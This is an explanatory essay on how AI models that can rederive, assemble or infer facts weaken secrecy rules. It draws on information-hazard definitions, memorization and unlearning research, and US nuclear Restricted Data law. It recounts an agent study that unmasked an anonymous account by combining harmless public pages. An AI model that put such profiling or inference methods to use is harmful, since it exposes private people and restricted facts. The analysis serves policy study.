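# Whether secrecy rules survive when AI systems can rederive restricted knowledge

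## What secrecy rules control and what it means to rederive a fact

A secrecy rule restricts who may learn, keep or pass on a piece of information. Governments classify weapons designs and diplomatic cables, companies have staff sign confidentiality agreements, hospitals limit access to patient records, and software firms ask researchers not to disclose a security flaw until a fix is ready. Most of these rules govern what one person may tell another, and they penalize anyone who shares the information with someone not allowed to have it.

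Such a rule has no effect on rederivation, which means working out a restricted fact from other information without receiving it from anyone who holds it. A chemist who calculates a confidential quantity from textbook data has received nothing from anybody and broken no promise. This gap mattered little for a long time because the work was slow and only a few specialists could do it. AI systems make the work easier. The derivation effort of a fact is the time, computing power, money and skill needed to rederive it.

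### Secrets that reasoning can and cannot reach

No amount of thinking will reveal some facts. In 1946, the physicist Louis Ridenour explained to a US Senate committee how these differ from facts that others can discover for themselves. If I think of a number and keep it to myself, Ridenour said, you can't find it unless I tell you. If I know the critical mass of uranium-235 needed for a bomb and keep that to myself, you can still find it without my help, so my silence may annoy you, but "it cannot keep you in ignorance."

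Arvin Quist took up the example in *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993), a chapter of a handbook on US classification that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online. In Quist's terms, a subjective secret is something people decide, such as the time and place of an invasion. It fits in a few words, anyone can understand it, planners can change it at the last moment, and it expires when the invasion begins. An adversary can get it only through espionage or disclosure. An objective secret is a fact of nature, or a technique for exploiting one. It usually fills long reports that only specialists can follow, and nobody can change the underlying fact. It may stay secret for years, but only because finding it takes effort. Passwords, troop positions and the names of agents are subjective secrets, while mathematical results are objective ones, like the critical mass.

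Secrecy therefore delays others in discovering objective secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, told Congress in 1945, in testimony that Quist reprints, that other nations could repeat the research if they spent the money, labor and time, and that "it is merely a case of relative speed." Groves considered the skill of American workers and managers another secret, and the largest one. Using a fact also requires materials and skilled workers, so Quist recommends separate controls on those, such as export restrictions.

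In another chapter of the handbook, *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, Quist advises that classifying a fact is usually not worthwhile if an adversary can "readily" obtain it by honest work, meaning with about a person-year of effort or less. If software cuts the effort of deriving a fact from five years to a few months, the fact falls within that limit. Quist still allows for silence about facts an adversary could work out, because other adversaries may not know them and because an adversary with a good estimate may lack confidence in it. For the latter reason, the US Department of Energy had a policy of neither confirming nor denying published statements on classified subjects.

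The division is less clear in practice, because decisions leave evidence that others can reason from. In 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* printed an account of the Battle of Midway from which a careful reader could have deduced that the United States had broken Japan's naval code. According to Quist, the Japanese never noticed. Unlike a long random password, a troop position or an agent's identity can usually be inferred from supply orders, travel records or photographs, and it stays secret only as long as nobody puts those together.

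### Three kinds of secrecy rule

Secrecy rules also differ in whom they bind. A holder-based rule binds people who received a fact in confidence or took it improperly. A payroll clerk whose contract has a confidentiality clause may not reveal a colleague's salary, but a neighbor who estimates it from job advertisements may repeat it to anyone. US prosecutions for leaks have mostly followed this pattern, and each depends on a person who had the information and disclosed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, the government has historically used the Espionage Act and related statutes against people with access to classified information and a duty to protect it who passed it to foreign agents. It has also prosecuted foreign agents who obtained such information unlawfully inside the country,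 and people who said they were acting for the public good.

A content-based rule covers a fact because of its content, whoever finds it. In England and Wales, it is an offense to publish the name of a person who has reported a rape, whether a journalist heard the name in court or worked it out from public records. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that the US "born secret" doctrine treats nuclear weapons information the same way, even when someone derives it without any classified source. A content-based rule therefore covers rederived facts, but enforcing it is harder than writing it, because the authorities must first learn that a stranger has found the fact, and the stranger may not know it is restricted.

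An effect-based rule restricts a disclosure according to how much it would help someone do harm. A newspaper covering a wave of car thefts may report that the thieves exploited the keyless entry system and leave out the steps. The editor is judging what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable it. The baseline for that judgment is what a given audience could already obtain or work out, with the tools it has, if nothing more were disclosed. Uplift is the help that a disclosure or a model gives beyond that baseline. If every reader can ask a chatbot how keyless entry fails and get a usable answer, the baseline has risen, so leaving out the steps protects less and the same rule permits more disclosure.

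### Language models, weights and open weights

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It contains layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. During training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. The finished model is essentially a very large file of these numerical weights.

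Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights. A developer can remove a document from the training data and train a new model, but this is very expensive. The new model may still produce the same content, because models generalize beyond the text they have seen.

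Some developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and letting customers send in questions. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can more easily strip out its safeguards and can run it without being monitored. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. A closed model's refusal to derive a restricted fact may therefore protect that fact for months rather than years, until an open-weight model of similar ability is available.

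### Four ways a model can produce a restricted fact

When a model answers a question with a fact that somebody wanted to keep secret, it may have repeated a restricted text from its training data, assembled scattered public pieces, inferred something that no text states, or discovered something new. The last three are forms of rederivation. Only the first is a leak in the ordinary sense, because somebody who held the fact put it into words and those words reached the training data.

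Language models can repeat some of their training text verbatim, but they do so unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), tested 14 models on 200 books. They took 50 tokens from a book, computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This is a strict test, because a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average to pass. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that the first few words of the opening chapter were enough to produce nearly the whole text.

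Such tests need long matching passages. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper puts the field's minimum at 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, and criticizes a rival study for counting five-word matches, which a fluent model can produce by coincidence. Many restricted facts are shorter than 37 words. If a model produces someone's random password, the password must have leaked, since the model is very unlikely to have guessed it. But if it produces a physical constant or the outline of an algorithm, the correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model read it or worked it out. Leaks are therefore hardest to prove for objective secrets like these.

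Assembly relies on what intelligence analysts call the mosaic effect, in which small pieces of information reveal more together than each does separately. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) takes this definition from the legal scholar David Pozen. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, measures the effect with an automated agent. Starting from little more than a name and an affiliation, the agent searched public pages and compiled personal profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. One of the paper's examples starts from an anonymous social media account. Its owner posts a masked acceptance email for a "first paper" at a named conference, and elsewhere praises the food near campus, under a location tag for a city with a single university. The conference's public list of accepted papers supplies the name. Each page was harmless, and the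 result, in the paper's words, "does not exist in any single source." An identity of this kind is a subjective secret in Quist's sense, and reasoning could recover it because it had left traces.

Models can also infer facts that no text states, even in pieces. The same paper repeats a known example in which a blogger complains of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a local driving maneuver that helps to place the writer in Melbourne. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, tested whether a model can make such connections during training itself. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements giving the distance between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. No single statement identified the city. The model could then say that City 50337 was Paris, and name a food people eat there, without writing out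 any reasoning. This ability was unreliable in the models of 2024, especially for more complicated structures. Still, the finding suggests that deleting every sentence that states a fact may not keep it out of a model, because the model may infer it from the hints that remain.

Later work on "unlearning", the attempt to make a trained model forget, ran into the same difficulty. Wang, Niu and colleagues give a harmless example in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). A model made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can recover the fact from knowing that both are children of Arthur and Molly. They propose looking for every chain of facts that leads to the target and removing at least one fact from each, but the model may need those facts for other purposes. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must forget tigers but still has to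 know about stripes to recognize zebras.

Document classification has a similar problem. A Canisius University blog post describes how ChatGPT, given two articles about invented animals, deduced that one species might dislike the other's barking, a point neither article made. Even after an official assigns a secrecy level to two documents, nobody can review in advance every conclusion a model might draw from the pair.

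Reports of successful inference call for some caution, because a correct answer can also be a good guess. Al Ameen, an independent researcher, separates the two in *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) by splitting a system's score into parts:

score = L × R + G

A system's score is L × R + G, where L is the share of questions that the public record answers, R is the share of those that the system gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck where the record has no answer. Al Ameen put 128 questions about each of sixteen invented firms to six systems, four of them language models. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave a correct answer, and always giving the most common answer would have earned most of any system's score. These proportions may not hold for real firms, but the formula does. A high score alone therefore cannot show that a record exposes its subject,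 because lucky answers also raise the score.

Discovery differs from inference mainly in how much search it takes to get from the starting points to the result. Every theorem follows from public axioms, yet finding a proof can take decades. Scientific facts may also require measurement. Quist's example is the number of neutrons released when a uranium-235 nucleus splits. Any competent scientist with the right materials and equipment can measure this, but a model without a laboratory cannot. Mathematics, cryptography and software don't require such measurements, so in those fields a model with enough computing power has everything the original discoverer had.

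### An answer without a source

Leak investigators work backwards from the leaked fact to the people who had access to it. When the fact comes from a model, they often can't trace it past the weights, which don't record which documents contributed to an answer. If the model inferred or discovered the fact, there may have been no disclosure to find. The developer may never have known the fact, and the user may only have asked a question. In that case, no one received anything in confidence, so a holder-based rule applies to no one. Content-based and effect-based rules can still apply to the developer who releases the model or the user who publishes its answer, but this means regulating people who never held the secret.

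Two questions determine how vulnerable a secret's protection is, whether the secret is a bomb design, a software flaw or a customer's address. Does the secrecy rule cover a person or machine that finds the fact independently? What does the rule still achieve once the fact is easy to find this way?

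## How information hazards have been defined

The term "information hazard" comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways knowledge can do damage. The paper uses it for any risk arising from the spread, or "potential dissemination", of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Biosecurity researchers and AI companies have since adopted the term, and several have changed its definition.

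### The parts of the definition

The word "true" in Bostrom's definition excludes misinformation. If a website wrongly calls a drug safe, readers may get hurt, but Bostrom would not count that as an information hazard. By the same definition, a recipe that a language model invents is an information hazard only if it happens to work, so a user who can't check the recipe can't tell whether it is one.

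"Potential dissemination" means that the risk exists before anyone spreads the fact. A sealed envelope counts if somebody might open it.

Information can harm the person who learns it, as a film spoiler does, or help that person harm someone else, as when a burglar learns that a family is on holiday. Bostrom excludes harm done by commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, and harm that is rightful. Whether information is a hazard depends partly on whose interests count, since when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces a hazard but society does not.

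The definition does not require the harm to be likely or to outweigh the information's benefits. Convergence Analysis's *What are information hazards?*, a forum post meant to clear up misuse of the term, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Bostrom wanted to list the ways knowledge can hurt people and deliberately left open how common or serious they are. He adds that the best response in many cases is to do nothing.

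### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information travels, and names six modes of transfer. A town treasure hunt with a cash prize gives a low-stakes example of each, since the worst outcomes are a spoiled game, a lost advantage or an upset player.

| Mode | What gets across | In the treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | A helper reveals the coordinates of the box |
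| Idea | A general idea without the details | A helper mentions that the clues form a map when laid side by side |
| Attention | A pointer to something people already know or could look up | A helper suggests another look at a poster that everyone has walked past |
| Template | An example to copy | A rival team watches how last year's winners divide the work, and does the same |
| Signaling | Something the sender's behavior gives away about them | A team asks for an easy hint, which tells its rivals that it is stuck |
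| Evocation | A reaction that depends on how someone tells a thing | A vivid story about a player lost in the woods frightens the children, where a plain warning would not |

Rederivation matters most for data, idea and attention hazards. Bostrom writes that an idea can be enough for "a suitably prepared developer", who can figure out the details. An idea hazard therefore differs from a data hazard in the effort needed to derive those details, and a model that can derive them reduces that effort. If anyone can use such a model, disclosing the idea reveals nearly as much as disclosing the data.

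Attention hazards may last longer. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task" in finding the best one. A public warning about the most dangerous option shortens that search, even if every fact in the warning was already published. Even with a model that can answer any question, a user still has to ask the right one. Users can also ask a model which questions to ask, so this obstacle is shrinking too, though nobody has shown how fast.

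Attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### No audience, baseline or date

Suppose the organizers of a treasure hunt encode a clue by shifting every letter one place in the alphabet, and every player has a phone app that can decode it in a second. The decoded clue fits Bostrom's definition just as well as one that would take a month to crack, because it is true and a helper could spoil the game by spreading it. The definition has no condition about who receives the information, what they could find out without it, or when to judge the risk.

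The definition doesn't specify whether the organizers should consider players who have the app or players who don't, or this year's app or next year's. This matters because the words "arises from" can fairly be read to exclude a clue that every player can decode, since telling them adds no risk. Bostrom also calls it a mistake to suppose that discussing a public idea can do no further harm, because discussion makes the idea more prominent. A fact that every reader could derive therefore still counts as hazardous, and the definition offers no way to rate it as less hazardous than others.

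Bostrom's paper considers baselines and dates, but its definition includes neither. In a passage on military research, he suggests that a country may be unable to keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. If so, inventing new generations faster would only speed up both sides. The baseline here is the enemy's present level. He also notes that the genomes of several dangerous pathogens were already public, and that this was becoming more worrying as machines for making DNA improved.

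Everyday usage has made the problem worse. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes an infohazard as true information that could harm people "if known". Under this definition, a fact would remain an infohazard forever, even if everybody knew it. An editor of the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry restored Bostrom's wording and cited attention hazards, in which people may already know the fact and the danger comes from bringing it up.

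### Facts that nobody passed on

Bostrom's definition refers only to spreading information, though his paper also discusses discovery. Convergence Analysis included discovery explicitly by writing of risks from "creating or spreading" true information. The addition covers a researcher who discovers something and tells no one. It also separates the decision to find something out from the decision to tell others. *Information hazards* (Aird, 2020), a follow-up forum post, describes several options for people who suspect they have a hazard. They can develop the information but withhold it for now, publish only part of it, show it to a few people, or watch whether others are about to find it.

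These options depend on somebody holding the fact long enough to decide what to do with it. A model answering a user's question may derive the fact and spread it in the same reply. The developer made the relevant decision months earlier by releasing the model, without knowing which facts it would derive.

One reader of the Convergence Analysis post asked whether several ideas could be hazardous only in combination. The post's author preferred to call each idea a hazard by itself, because the others might turn up later. This fits the idea of a risk, but it covers a great deal of information once software can easily combine public pieces. Under this definition, the list of accepted conference papers that helped to unmask an anonymous account in the profiling study described earlier would have been an information hazard from the day the organizers posted it.

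*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) dealt with rederivation more directly. The paper, mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, adopts Bostrom's definition and counts a model's correct inference of a sensitive fact as a hazard alongside a leak. As an example of a leak, it cites the chatbot Lee Luda, which gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. It illustrates inference with a hypothetical case in which a user asks about NASA's biggest security weakness and the model answers with classified information it worked out from a large collection of documents. Weidinger and colleagues also expected that models might one day infer a military strategy or a business secret in this way. They listed leaks of private data as "observed" and inference as only "anticipated", but automated profiling has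 since shown that inference about individuals works in practice.

A leak and an inference may look the same to the victim, but they need different remedies. A leak happens because the model has stored some of its training text, so the developer can clean that text or train with differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a model reveals about any one person. An inference can succeed even when the training data contains nothing private about the person, because the model relies on patterns in other people's data. Cleaning the data won't prevent that. Weidinger and colleagues suggest stopping the model from making certain kinds of inference in particular applications.

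Their discussion also shows that the requirement of truth can be awkward. An employer who relies on a model's guess about an applicant's religion may discriminate against that person whether the guess is right or wrong, but only a correct guess counts as an information hazard.

Weidinger and colleagues don't treat every correct inference as harmful. Exposing a secret can protect people, and they recommend deciding case by case whether to release research and datasets. They concede that this kind of control may not be possible for what a model reveals. A definition that includes inference covers facts that nobody leaked, but it doesn't settle which inferences a developer should prevent.

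### Who might use the information

A typology from biosecurity sorts information hazards into four combinations, according to whether the information is a new idea or an implementation detail and whether the recipient is malicious or careless. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, summarizes it in a collection of notes on information hazards. In a birdwatching analogy, the idea might be that a drone with a heat-sensing camera can find the nests of rare birds, and the details might be the best altitude and time of day. An egg thief who learns either is a malicious recipient, and a photographer who flies too close and scares the parents away is a careless one.

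Careless people matter for rules about AI models because a model that refuses users with bad intentions may still help careless users who mean no harm. The typology doesn't describe how skilled the recipients are, though the same details help a beginner egg thief much more than one with years of field experience.

The AI company Conjecture specifies more precisely who may receive information, down to individuals. Its 2022 policy calls the word "infohazard" "underspecified" because people use it both for facts that hurt the hearer and for facts that make collective destruction more likely if they spread. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each project gets one of three levels. A secret project has a written list of the people who may know about it. Certain groups, whose boundaries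 may be vague, may know about a private project, and anyone may know about a public one.

The company argues for sharing secrets with few people, using a simple calculation. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, all of them keep it with probability pⁿ. For 30 people, that probability is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

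This calculation covers leaks only. If outsiders have a probability r of deriving the fact themselves over the same period, the secret survives with probability

pⁿ × (1 − r)

If each person is 99% likely to keep the secret, cutting the circle from 30 people to 5 raises the chance that nobody leaks it from 74% to 95%. But if the chance of rederivation, r, is 50%, the secret's overall chance of surviving rises only from 37% to 48%, and it can't exceed 50% however small the circle is. Keeping the circle small helps less as models increase r.

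Conjecture's policy is a holder-based rule. Under it, staff may not reveal that the company uses, or is interested in, certain published techniques, because the news would draw attention to them. This part of the policy should survive rederivation well, because a company's choice of what to work on is a subjective secret in Quist's sense. Outsiders can't derive it from the literature, though they might infer it from job advertisements or purchases.

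The policy is weaker on how to choose a level. Any project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret, and an "appointed infohazard coordinator" settles doubtful cases. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, objects that this leaves the sorting to the coordinator's discretion, with no analysis of why information belongs at a particular level and no accountability for mistakes. Kembery also notes that no other company had published an explicit policy like this. Conjecture requires every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree before a private project becomes public. It doesn't require anyone to check whether others could already work the information out, so a project could stay secret after secrecy had stopped achieving anything.

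### What people could find out anyway

Aird comes closer to a baseline, with a quick test of two quantities. Potency is the size of the effect the information could have. Counterfactual rarity depends on how many other people already have the information or will soon get it anyway. If potency is low, there is no need to worry. If potency is high and rarity is low, hiding the information won't help much, so it makes more sense to control its use, for example by outlawing building a weapon whose principles everyone knows. Restricting the information itself is worth considering only when both are high.

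The word "soon" gives the test a rough time frame. But the test measures how many people have the information, and any user of a model could obtain a fact by asking even if nobody knows it yet. Aird's signs of rarity include how much specialist knowledge a discovery takes and how counterintuitive it is. Both are estimates of how hard the fact is to derive, and a new model can suddenly change them without anyone publishing the fact. People who use the test would have to repeat it whenever a stronger model comes out.

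Nonlinear's notes include the view that anything public or derivable is safe, along with several replies. One is that experts misjudge what is obvious. A typical criminal may miss a simple insight but could pick it up from an article. Another is that seeing how something could be misused in principle may be harder than carrying it out. The notes mention the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible long before publicity set off a series of cases. This single anecdote can't show how large such effects usually are, but it suggests that a baseline should describe a particular audience, because what a government laboratory can work out is a poor guide to what an amateur will think of.

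Weidinger and colleagues use a baseline in passing when they describe facts that "would be difficult for the user to otherwise gather or infer". In 2021, "otherwise" mostly meant without a language model. Many users now have access to several. A developer that ignores its rivals' models when making this comparison will count as uplift information that its customers could quickly get elsewhere.

The biosecurity typology also includes a category for information that is harmless today but becomes dangerous through later advances. For example, an old field notebook that describes a nest by the shape of the surrounding trees did not reveal the nest's location until anyone could search satellite images for those trees. Under this category, a hazard can grow without a new disclosure. A rule based on it would be hard to limit, however, because almost any detailed record might become useful to somebody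 with better tools.

The official US definition of "dual-use research of concern", which Nonlinear also quotes, is narrower. It covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected, "based on current understanding", to yield knowledge that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Unless someone reviews the research again, a judgment based on current understanding misses threats that later tools make possible.

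*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) applies Bostrom's definition to language models essentially unchanged and predicts that the hazards will increase as models become more capable. Under that definition they almost have to, since a better model can state more true things that might help someone do harm. The forecast is less certain if hazards are measured by how much a model adds to what everyone could already find out. Progress in AI also raises that baseline, so the uplift from any one model could grow or shrink.

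*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the comparison part of a formal rule. The designers of a prediction system specify a harmful event, H. Before releasing a prediction, the system estimates how likely H is if it answers and how likely H is if it abstains. It withholds the prediction when

log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. If it would raise the chance from 40% to 41%, the difference is only about 0.04. With α set at 0.5, the system would withhold the former answer and release the latter, although each adds one percentage point of risk. The rule is therefore most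 sensitive to answers that make a rare harm much more likely.

If every user could derive a fact instantly, the two estimates should be nearly equal, and the system would answer. Bostrom's definition can't produce that result. But the rule assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and that no action follows when the system abstains. That assumption fails when a user who gets no answer asks another model. Other marginal-risk tests, which also compare disclosure with what would happen without it, face the same difficulty.

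### How broad should the definition be?

Bostrom's broad wording is useful in practice because it encourages people to stop and think before anyone can measure the harm. Measuring uplift takes time, and in some fields the experiments would themselves produce the dangerous information. Researchers who wait can still publish later, but they can't undo publication. Bostrom writes that the physicists whose basic research led to nuclear weapons could perhaps be excused for carrying on without a second thought, but that doing so today would be negligent. A definition that required proof of uplift would have given those physicists no reason to pause, since nobody could have measured the uplift from early work on the atom.

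The disadvantage is that the definition can cover almost anything. Bostrom applies it to hide-and-seek, and to medical advances that may contribute to overpopulation by saving infants' lives. He concludes that information hazards are "ubiquitous". Convergence Analysis advises against labeling all of biology an information hazard, and suggests the term "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Aird warns that constantly worrying about such hazards would be "paralyzing".

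A label this broad also gives a lot of discretion to whoever applies it. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives people status, so they tend to see publication as a threat. Secrecy also excludes people who might notice that a restriction is pointless.

How much this matters depends on how the definition is used. A broad definition has few drawbacks as a prompt for reflection, since a scientist who pauses over a harmless paper loses a few days. A law or company policy that blocks publication has much greater drawbacks, and Bostrom left policy outside the scope of his paper. A rule built on his wording would also become stricter over time without being amended, because as models get better at combining facts, more harmless facts could lead to something harmful.

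## Nuclear weapons information: secret whoever works it out

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, a fact about nuclear bomb design is secret in the United States even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. The government has only occasionally used this very broad power over private people and companies, and no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. Getting the material for a bomb has also been a bigger obstacle than getting the design.

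### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act's term for this information is Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, the term covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. In the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, "design" includes both a blueprint and the research behind it.

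Information leaves the category only when officials remove it. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires them to keep the category under review and to declassify any information that could be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security."

Read literally, the definition would cover much of any university's physics library, but a regulation narrows it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Energy Department's director of classification decides whether new information belongs in the category, and it is presumed to belong until then. The director considers whether the fact is so widely known, or so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", that classifying it would discredit the system. Other criteria include how much the fact would help a foreign government or a terrorist group get a weapon, and whether publication would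 benefit the public. The director cannot classify the fact if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Detailed weapon designs are initially presumed secret, while mathematics, chemistry and physics are generally presumed open.

A fact enters the classification system because of its subject, and its likely effects help decide whether it stays there. The criterion about knowledgeable observers is a baseline, but the regulation doesn't specify what tools those observers have. Suppose a public chatbot can explain a fact. One official might release the fact as readily apparent, while another might keep it classified because many of the chatbot's users would never have found it alone and an official release would confirm that the chatbot is right. The criteria aren't ranked, so both officials could defend their decisions.

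The department must recheck its classification guides against these criteria at least once every five years. Five years is a long time if each new generation of AI models changes what observers can work out.

### How ordinary classification differs

Most other US government secrets, such as military plans and diplomatic reports, fall under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), which replaced earlier orders. Officials may classify information under the order only if the government produced, owns or controls it, or if someone else produced it for the government. They must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

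If an amateur works out the range of a new military aircraft from photographs and an engineering textbook, the executive order on classification gives officials no power to classify the estimate, even if it exactly matches the figure in the air force's classified files. If the amateur instead worked out a detail of a warhead, the Atomic Energy Act would cover it. In *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), published in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood gives the example of a private citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin, to which the government could then claim a lawful right.

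| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | The government's, or information under its control | Anyone's |
| How it becomes secret | An official decides to classify it | It fits the definition, and no official has released it |
| How long it stays secret | Usually 10 years and up to 25, with a few exceptions | No fixed limit |
| After an unauthorized disclosure | It stays classified | It stays classified, though a credible disclosure leads officials to consider releasing it |

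Ordinary classification has time limits, but key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are among the exceptions, so even under the general system they can stay secret for an unusually long time.

US law rarely lets the government restrict information that private parties produce. Besides the Atomic Energy Act, Aftergood counted only one law that does, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to patent applications. The Congressional Research Service's longer list includes arms export regulations and bioterrorism laws, but some of the provisions on it cover information the government owns. Officials have also tried to control private work on cryptography, as the section on encryption describes.

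### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Both systems let officials classify a combination of facts that are harmless individually. Under the executive order, they may do so if the combination reveals an association or relationship that deserves classification and that the separate items don't reveal.

The nuclear regulation distinguishes two ways that pieces of information can be secret together when they are not secret individually. In classification by association, a few facts imply a secret when someone combines them in a specific way. For example, a reader who learns from one notice that a warehouse has installed a freezer, and from another that only one of the company's products needs freezing, can work out what is in the warehouse. In classification by compilation, the value comes from the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection. For example, someone with a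 year of train departures can see which line carries the most freight, although they would learn very little from a single departure.

These rules are a legal response to the mosaic effect, and whether they cover private work depends on the classification system. Under the executive order, an official can classify a government database compiled from public records, but not a private researcher's database of the same records. If the information is nuclear, the private database can become Restricted Data too.

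Both rules work best when an official can compare the collection with a classification guide. A language model may combine the facts for the first time while answering a question, so no official sees the combination before the user does.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine based in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The freelance writer Howard Morland had written it under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." According to Princeton CITP, Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined publicly available material in a way that revealed a physics breakthrough few people knew about.

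The government went to court before the article appeared. The Western District of Wisconsin's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) recounts that Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 against publishing or passing on any Restricted Data in the article. Warren held a hearing on March 26 and issued findings of fact and conclusions of law two days later. The result was a preliminary injunction, which keeps a ban in place until the court decides the whole case. The encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive* calls it the first injunction of its kind in American history, because it stopped a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

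The government admitted that the science in the article was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from explaining "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Under this compilation argument, Morland could have broken the law by thinking carefully about material anyone was free to read.

Under the Act, communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton CITP read the decision as giving this condition very little weight. Once the government had shown that the information could do harm, Warren seems to have assumed that the publisher had reason to believe so.

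A content-based rule may cover everyone, but the authorities have to enforce it against one person at a time. Warren's orders bound the magazine, its staff and Morland, and somebody else made the information public while the magazine's appeal was pending. That left the courts with nothing to protect, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on October 1, 1979, less than seven months after the first order.

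The early ending also meant that no higher court considered the free-speech question. The best argument for a ban is that nobody can take back a weapon design once readers have it, so punishment afterwards comes too late. The arguments against a ban are that Morland had never promised to keep quiet, and that a power to ban new combinations of public facts could extend to almost any serious writing on the subject. The government still has that power, but doesn't know whether it would survive a determined challenge.

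### Classifying a private invention

Morland had rederived a secret that the government already held, but the Act also covers facts that are new to everyone. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers, which the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing since 1992. In 1996, USEC, a uranium enrichment company, bought the rights to develop it further. Although private companies had done the work, the Energy Secretary classified parts of the process as Restricted Data in June 2001.

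Secrecy News reported that SILEX was supposed to be cheaper than existing methods and might make it easier to enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. An official described the procedure as "non-adversarial", and the owners didn't contest the decision, perhaps partly because secrecy also keeps a process from competitors. The case is therefore weak evidence that the rule would work against someone who wanted to publish.

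Secrecy News later called SILEX the only such case, then corrected itself. One official remembered a similar laser technology, and a former official recalled that the government had treated some of the private company KMS Fusion's fusion work as classified in the early 1970s. The correction also mentions a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to report any process shown to work. Such a notice can work for companies building enrichment equipment, which are fairly easy to find and have lawyers who read public notices. It would be unlikely to reach someone who gets an answer from a chatbot at home.

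Public interest groups objected to classifying private information at all, and in 1998 the department adopted a rule that limits how it may do so. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information, and the decision must be in writing. The department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but doesn't have to give any details. When the Federation of American Scientists reviewed *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, SILEX was still the most recent example of private information being classified.

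Requiring a signature from the head of a department is a reasonable safeguard for a decision that comes up once in a decade or two, but it would be unworkable if models regularly produced facts that might qualify. The regulation is also unclear about which provision applies, before anyone signs, to a fact that someone has just worked out at home. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until an official decides otherwise, yet only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify information from private sources.

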